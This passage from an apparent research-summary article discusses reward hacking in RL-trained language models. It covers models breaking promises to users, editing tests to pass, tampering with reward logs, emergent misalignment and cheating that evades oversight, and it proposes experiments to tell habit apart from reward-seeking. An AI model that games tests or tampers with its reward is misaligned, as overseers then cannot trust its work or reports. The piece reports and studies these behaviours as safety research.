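| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Late in training, the odds of a broken promise were nearly 70 times as high in the copy that learned the grader rewarded finishing the task as in the copy that learned it rewarded honesty. Early in training, they were about twice as high. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates in both copies. The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so nearly all the difference between the copies came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. After learning this, the model mostly behaved honestly.

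This is the best evidence so far that RL can make a language model pursue goals rather than only act from habit. But it comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result with a new model would be hard to interpret. Because the documents describe what the grader rewards, they don't distinguish a model that wants to pass the task as graded from one that wants reward.

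These results also do not contradict Turner's prediction about systems that choose reward over completing their task. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to complete the task and never tried to influence the grader. Following a hint instead of the user's instruction is closer to what Turner meant, but it still does not involve trying to change how anyone assigns the reward.

### When training rewards cheating

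Højmark and colleagues tested two more models, which Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The table shows how far each model shifted towards the grader's preference when choosing between two styles of Python code, averaged over three opposing parties.

| Model | Shift before it learned to cheat | Shift afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
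| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The documents didn't mention editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned a general tendency to satisfy graders along with the trick. Kimi's behavior shifted less, so habit could explain more of it. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader, which may be less relevant to a model from another company. Redwood's researchers independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster.

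Earlier training against cheating didn't prevent this kind of learning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written principles, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained it with RL on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Without training on the principles, the model's cheating rate on a set of impossible coding problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Models trained on the principles also learned to cheat on such problems, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the principles during the RL.

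On written tasks that looked nothing like coding, however, the principled models still cheated less than the original. The cheating they had learned was partly tied to the setting where it brought reward, which fits a habit, or one of Turner and Pope's shards, better than a single goal of reward. The experiment is also relevant to Turner's suggestion that a robot that already cares about trash has a reason to leave the reward button alone. These models had a principle against cheating, but reward overrode it in the setting where cheating was rewarded. Turner's robot would have to foresee what the training would do to it, and these models may not have been able to.

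### What else changes

A model that learns to cheat may also learn to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarding open cheating increased misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations. They also suggest that a reward-seeking model might try to take control of the process that assigns its reward, citing the same study and Denison and colleagues' 2024 Anthropic study of reward tampering.

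Developers can partly prevent the spread by telling a model during training that the cheat is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model performs the same cheat for the same reward with or without permission, so reward alone can't explain why permission reduces the spread. Training seems to strengthen the model's understanding of what it is doing as well as the action, so a model that cheats with permission learns something different from one that cheats without it. This is close to Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to an action. However, Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Jose and Stastny in which documents that presented cheating as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to cheat.

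Cheating doesn't always lead to broader misbehaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes cheating that came from RL without leading to extreme misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the 2025 study's tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. One commenter on the first result suggested that safety training may have separated cheating from malice, or that newer models were trained on text about coding assistants that cheat without being evil. Another possibility is that the misbehaviour appears only in situations that resemble the training.

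Cheating can also spread without any reward. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained on examples of cheating that did little harm, their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. After training on examples with no oversight to evade, the rate of successful cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent. The tasks were similar in structure, so the models didn't have to generalize very far. But a model can clearly learn to exploit graders by imitation, so finding this tendency in a model doesn't prove that RL caused it.

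### Separating the grade from the reward

In nearly all these experiments, passing the task and getting reward go together. Researchers would have to separate passing from reward to tell the three explanations apart. They could make several copies of a coding model that has learned to edit tests and use Højmark and colleagues' method to give each copy a different belief about its situation.

| What the copy believes | If it has a habit | If it wants to pass as graded | If it wants reward |
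| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reviewer, not the tests, decides whether it passes, and passing brings reward | Edits the tests | Tries to satisfy the reviewer | Tries to satisfy the reviewer |
| The tests decide whether it passes, but a number in a log file sets its reward | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Edits the log file |
| The tests decide whether it passes, and nothing brings reward | Edits the tests | Edits the tests | Has no reason to edit anything |

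The first row separates a habit from the two goals, and the other rows separate the goals from each other. A real model would probably show a mixture, which researchers could measure by comparing the rates. If it edited the tests in 60 per cent of attempts when passing brought reward and in 50 per cent when nothing brought reward, only a sixth of its cheating would depend on reward. A model that wanted reward as a means to a later aim would also edit the log file, so researchers would need something like Mallen and colleagues' honest tests to identify it.

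The model might not distinguish a grade from a reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed that o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably in its reasoning, which is understandable because the three almost always coincided in training. Researchers would therefore have to write each set of documents in several different wordings. If the model edited the log file under one wording and the tests under another, it would have no stable preference between the two goals.
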